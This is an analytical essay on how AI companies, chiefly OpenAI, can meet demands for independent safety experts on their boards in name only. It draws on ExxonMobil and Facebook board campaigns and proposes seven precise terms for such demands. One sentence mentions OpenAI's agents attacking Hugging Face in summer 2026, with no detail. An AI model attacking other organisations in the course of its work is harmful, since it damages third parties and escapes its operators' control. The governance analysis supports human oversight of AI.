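The right to elect a director achieves nothing while the seat is empty, as one of the Trust's seats at Anthropic has been since May 2026. Companies have other ways to accept a demand about their boards and go on making the same decisions. This can happen without bad faith, because a vague demand leaves the details to the people who run the company, and they will usually pick details that suit them.

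### Ways to comply without changing much

A board demand is easiest to meet in name only when it lets the company decide who qualifies. As You Sow's *Facebook* (2019), a shareholder proposal, asked Facebook's board to nominate someone widely recognised as an expert on human or civil rights, "as reasonably determined by Facebook's Board". The directors whom the proposal criticised would have judged their own compliance. OpenAI's agreement with California has a similar weakness, because OpenAI Group's board judges its own directors' independence. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain counted six of OpenAI's ten directors as having commercial ties to the company or its market. It still accepted that the board had its independent majority if the test excluded only employees and managers.

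A seat may also come without a vote. When a news report counts an observer as a full director, as Axios did with Paul Christiano, the company gets credit for a voting director it does not have.

Long deadlines have much the same effect as vacancies. The attorneys general gave OpenAI a year to have a second director who served only on the Foundation's board, and the company took more than ten months. When its agents attacked Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, OpenAI still lacked that second director but was not in breach of the term.

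A company can also weaken a dissenting director by enlarging the board, without taking away any of the director's powers. On a board of four, one director has 25 percent of the votes and needs two allies for a majority. If the company adds six people, that director has 10 percent and needs five allies. OpenAI's board had nine members when Zico Kolter joined and now has eleven, so his share of the vote has fallen from 11 percent to 9 percent. There is no sign that OpenAI added directors to weaken his vote.

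Finally, management may be able to remove the new member. When OpenAI created its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, five of the nine members were employees whom Sam Altman could dismiss.

### What one word can change

The two attorneys general worded the promise about the second director differently. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires that "at least one current NFP director", besides the SSC's chair, serve only on the nonprofit's board. The Delaware Department of Justice described a commitment that at least two directors, including the chair, would not serve on the Group's board.

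Christiano's appointment clearly satisfies the Delaware version. It satisfies California's if "current" means a director at the time of the deadline, but not if it means someone who was already a director when OpenAI signed in October 2025, because Christiano joined eleven months later. OpenAI seems at first to have meant someone who was already a director, since it wrote that a second Foundation director would "transition" to serving exclusively on the Foundation's board.

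Moving an existing director would have taken one person off the Group's board and reduced the overlap between the two boards. Appointing Christiano left the existing directors in place. He probably adds more to safety oversight than a transferred director would have, but his appointment does less to reduce the overlap, which was the reason for the promise. There is no public sign that California has objected.

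### A more precise demand

"Put independent safety experts on the board" leaves almost everything open, including which of OpenAI's two boards it means. Campaigners could replace it with seven terms:

1. At least two voting members of the body that can halt a model's release, and at least a third of all its members, are safety experts.
2. A safety expert has spent at least five of the past ten years mainly on alignment, loss of control or testing for dangerous capabilities, and has published work that other researchers can check.
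3. The expert has not worked for the company in the past three years, owns no shares in it, and neither runs nor partly owns an organisation that does business or competes with it.
4. Directors who are neither executives nor investors nominate the expert, and the chief executive has no vote on the choice.
5. Only those directors can remove the expert before the term ends. They need a serious reason, such as misconduct or neglect, and must publish it.
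6. The expert has a full vote on everything the body decides.
7. The company fills a vacancy within 90 days. If it is late, it cannot release a more capable model until an outside evaluator has reviewed it.

The first term, on expert members, needs both a minimum number and a minimum proportion. If it set only a number, the company could enlarge the committee until two experts had little influence. A proportion alone would let a committee of three have just one expert, with no technical colleague to check their reasoning.

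Like the rule on financial experts, the second term describes work that a person has done, and it is much narrower than the requirement in Boeing's settlement. It deliberately does not test opinions, because a company would never agree to such a test and the field could not agree on one. A researcher who thought the dangers were exaggerated could therefore qualify.

Rules for removing directors are harder to get right. A director whom nobody can remove may stop attending meetings or leak secrets, but if a simple majority can remove an expert at any time, the expert has to avoid annoying it. OpenAI would probably have to put the fifth term in the Foundation's bylaws, since a board can normally replace a committee's members whenever it likes.

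### Testing both versions on OpenAI

The table applies the vague demand and the seven terms to OpenAI on four dates. A dash means there was no expert for the term to apply to.

| | May 2024 | September 2024 | October 2025 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body that could halt a release | Board of 7 | SSC of 4, with the board | SSC of 4 | SSC of 5, probably |
| Voting members who may be experts | None | Kolter | Kolter | Christiano and Kolter |
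| Experts left after the test of ties | None | None | None | Christiano |
| Chief executive had no vote on choosing them | – | Not public | Not public | Not public |
| Protection from removal | – | None published | None published | None published |
| Full vote on the body | – | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deadline for filling expert seats | None | None | None | None |
| Vague demand | Not met | Met | Met | Met |
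| Precise demand | Not met | Not met | Not met | Not met |

OpenAI met neither version of the demand in May 2024, but it could have claimed to meet the vague one. Its new committee included the company's head of alignment science, John Schulman, and OpenAI promised to consult outside specialists, among them the former cybersecurity officials Rob Joyce and John Carlin. OpenAI also had outside directors, but none of them was a safety expert.

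The two versions of the demand give different verdicts from September 2024 onward. That month, OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) announced an "independent Board oversight committee" chaired by Kolter, and most readers would have said that OpenAI now had an independent safety expert on its board. Under the precise version, his research may not qualify, and he fails the third term because he co-founded Gray Swan, which has worked for OpenAI. He would pass that term if he has since given up his interest in Gray Swan.

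OpenAI's October 2025 agreement with California made the committee's powers much more secure but still set no qualification for its members. The Foundation could therefore have filled every seat except the chair with directors from the Group's board who had no technical background. OpenAI did not respond when the news organisation CalMatters asked how it would preserve the Foundation's independence, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025).

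By December 2026, OpenAI has one expert fewer than the first term requires. If campaigners allowed business ties that a member had disclosed, Kolter might fill the gap, and the dispute would then be over whether his research qualifies. OpenAI would still not meet the precise demand, because no published rule protects the experts or sets a deadline for replacing them.

Several of these points cannot be settled from the public record. OpenAI has not published how Altman voted when the board chose Kolter and Christiano. The unpublished documents on the committee's authority might contain rules on removal, and a "full vote" could cover more or less than it appears to. The simplest improvement to the demand would be an eighth term requiring the company to publish evidence that it has met the other seven.

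The precise demand is useful even though OpenAI has failed it at every date, because it shows that the number of qualified experts rose from zero to one with Christiano's appointment. The vague version has the same result before and after he was appointed.

### ExxonMobil's climate scientist

Campaigners spent years asking ExxonMobil for an expert director. In April 2016, the company opposed a shareholder proposal to put a climate expert on its board, according to Eos' *ExxonMobil Adds Climate Expert to Its Board*, and the proposal failed at the shareholder meeting that May. Fortune (2016) reported that only one of eleven climate-related proposals passed at ExxonMobil's and Chevron's meetings that day. It concerned proxy access, which lets shareholders put their own candidates on the company's ballot, and more than 60 percent of ExxonMobil's shareholders backed it.

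In January 2017, ExxonMobil appointed Susan Avery, an atmospheric scientist who had run the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution. *ExxonMobil names climate scientist to its board* (2017) reports that she had earlier described the message of climate science as to "get off fossil fuels as much as possible". The investors who had campaigned for a climate expert welcomed her in ICCR's *Shareholders Welcome Appointment of Climate Expert to ExxonMobil Board* (2017). Like General Motors when it picked Leon Sullivan, ExxonMobil responded to a campaign by choosing a director itself, and it chose a credible one.

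ExxonMobil's board had thirteen directors, according to the company, so Avery had about 8 percent of the votes. Four months after she joined, 62.3 percent of shareholders voted for a proposal that the company disclose how efforts to limit global warming would affect its business. A similar proposal had won 38 percent the year before, and management had recommended voting against both, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists (2017). Avery may have argued for disclosure in private, but ExxonMobil agreed to publish the analysis only that December, after the shareholder vote.

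An ExxonMobil spokesman told Eos that the company had always had scientists on its board. The campaigners asked for a climate expert. If they had asked for a scientist, the company could have replied that it already had one.

### Engine No. 1's three directors

In 2021, shareholders forced three new directors onto ExxonMobil's twelve-seat board. Engine No. 1, a small hedge fund with about 0.02 percent of the shares, had nominated four candidates. Axios' *Climate activists score a third ExxonMobil board seat* (2021) attributed the result largely to big institutional investors such as BlackRock and State Street, and partly to ExxonMobil's uneven financial performance. The candidate who lost, Anders Runevad, was a former wind energy executive.

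People disagree about what the three directors changed at ExxonMobil. Andrew Logan of Ceres, a network of investors concerned with sustainability, told Sustainable Investor two years later that the shake-up had a "material impact". He said the company had refused for 20 years to set even a simple target for reducing emissions, and had never let investors meet the board. But Argus Media reported that ExxonMobil had already set modest emissions targets before the vote, so the new directors cannot take credit for those, though pressure from the campaign may have helped.

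The critics' best evidence is ExxonMobil's $60 billion purchase of Pioneer Natural Resources, completed in May 2024. *The Revolution That Wasn't* (2024), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, pointed out that the deal more than doubled ExxonMobil's production in the Permian Basin in Texas.

Engine No. 1's campaign at ExxonMobil avoided nearly every way a board demand can be met in name only. Outsiders nominated the new directors, the directors could vote, and there were three of them. But they owed shareholders the same duty as the other nine, and Engine No. 1 had itself promised shareholders better returns. A director could believe in climate change and still think that buying Pioneer, an oil producer, was good business. No qualification or voting rule would have prevented that, because the problem was what the board was supposed to achieve.

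### Facebook's missing civil rights expert

The proposal for a human or civil rights expert on the board of Facebook, now Meta, won 4.06 percent of the vote, according to PRI's *Human/Civil Rights Expert on Board at FACEBOOK, INC*. Mark Zuckerberg held about 58 percent of the votes, by the estimate in Trillium's *Facebook, Inc* (2020), enough to defeat any proposal. But his control does not explain such a low figure, because even if he cast all his votes against the proposal, it won only about a tenth of the rest.

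Other proposals did far better among the same shareholders. Trillium calculated that 68 percent of votes from outside the company's leadership supported an independent chair in 2019. PRI's *Disclosure of voting results based on class of shares* reports estimates that most independent shareholders also backed an outside assessment of Facebook's effects on human rights. They evidently cared about human rights but did not want to reserve a board seat for the subject. An assessment informs every shareholder, whereas a single director would have had to persuade a board that Zuckerberg controlled.

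Facebook hired a civil rights lawyer, Roy Austin, as a vice president in January 2021. Its civil rights auditors and an advertising boycott had put much more pressure on it than the proposal had. The company now had a senior employee focused on civil rights, but he had no vote on the board and worked for the managers whose decisions he was supposed to question.

### Climate directors and emissions

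Research on directors and emissions offers only indirect evidence, because it has mostly measured things other than climate expertise. *Climate Boards* (2025) studied directors who had lived through unusually severe natural disasters. Companies with more of these directors were more likely to set emissions targets. According to a summary by Disclosure Hub (2025), one more such director for every ten was also associated with about 3 percent lower greenhouse gas emissions relative to the size of the business.

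Most of the effect came from directors on governance, audit or sustainability committees, and much less came from those on pay, finance or risk committees. If the same holds for AI, campaigners should care which committee an expert joins as well as whether the expert gets a seat. These directors were also more likely to be involved with nonprofit organisations, which suggests that their values mattered as well as their knowledge. But companies that already planned to cut emissions may have been more inclined to appoint such people.

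A mix of skills and experience may matter too. Norwegian SciTech News' *Boardroom diversity affects carbon emissions* (2024) describes research that found companies' emissions were related to the mix of skills, experience, and insiders and outsiders on their boards, but not to the mix of gender, ethnicity and age. That is a reason not to fill an AI safety committee entirely with alignment researchers.

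### What precision costs

A strict definition of expertise can leave very few people who qualify. In August 2024, MSCI's *Who's the Climate Expert on Board?* applied detailed criteria to the directors of 164 companies with high emissions, and only 78 of 1,986, or 4 percent, qualified as climate experts. Unless some of them sat on several boards, at least 86 of the companies had none. The count covers only sitting directors, so it does not show how many other people could have served, and many companies had probably never looked. But alignment is a much younger and smaller field than climate science, and its researchers have rarely run anything large.

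Precise wording can also exclude people by accident. If the third term had barred anyone who worked for a customer of the company, it would have excluded Christiano, because he works for the US government, which buys OpenAI's products. It would also have excluded professors at any university that pays for ChatGPT. If the three-year limit had covered positions at competitors as well as at OpenAI, Christiano would have been ineligible until April 2027, because he was a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust until April 2024.

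Each extra term gives a company something else to refuse. Managers who dislike the whole idea can object to the 90-day deadline and appear reasonable. American rules also let companies exclude shareholder proposals that try to micromanage them, so a proposal with seven terms might never reach a vote. A detailed demand suits a negotiation with an attorney general better, because the attorney general can bargain over the terms one at a time. In a shareholder proposal, it may be better to ask only for the number of seats, the vote and the published evidence, and leave the rest for later.

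Token compliance is harder to prevent. A company could search for the most agreeable person who meets the definition, appoint them just before the deadline and never give them any staff. Precise terms limit this by requiring that the appointee at least has done the research and has a vote, but they cannot ensure that the appointee will ask difficult questions.

### Expertise against independence

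The second and third terms are hard to meet together because the leading AI developers employ many of the people who know most about controlling advanced AI, and used to employ many of the others. Christiano's years leading alignment research at OpenAI are a large part of why he is qualified and also the main reason to doubt his independence.

Researchers who have never worked for a developer often depend on money from people with a stake in one. Open Philanthropy was for years the largest funder of AI safety research, and most of its money came from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021, as did Jaan Tallinn, another important funder of the field. Open Philanthropy also gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and its head, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy disclosed at the time that Paul Christiano and Dario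 Amodei, both then at OpenAI, were its technical advisers and shared a house with Karnofsky.

A ban on anyone who has ever taken money from a developer or its backers would exclude a large part of the field, including some of the companies' harshest critics. A grant from a foundation whose donor owns Anthropic shares is a much weaker tie than owning the shares oneself.

Campaigners could ask for both expertise and independence on a committee, instead of requiring both from every director. On a committee of five, two members could be experts with disclosed past ties to the industry, and two could be people with no ties to it. The experts would explain the evidence, and the members without ties could notice if the experts were too lenient towards former colleagues. Those members would still depend on someone else's technical judgement, but they could rely on the experts instead of the managers.

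If campaigners have to relax one rule, the rule against past employment is probably the best choice. A former employee may be too loyal, but that loyalty tends to weaken with time, and a former employee knows which questions managers would prefer not to answer. Shares and current contracts give a director a reason to favour the company at every vote. Candidates can sell shares or end contracts before joining the board, but they can't change where they used to work.
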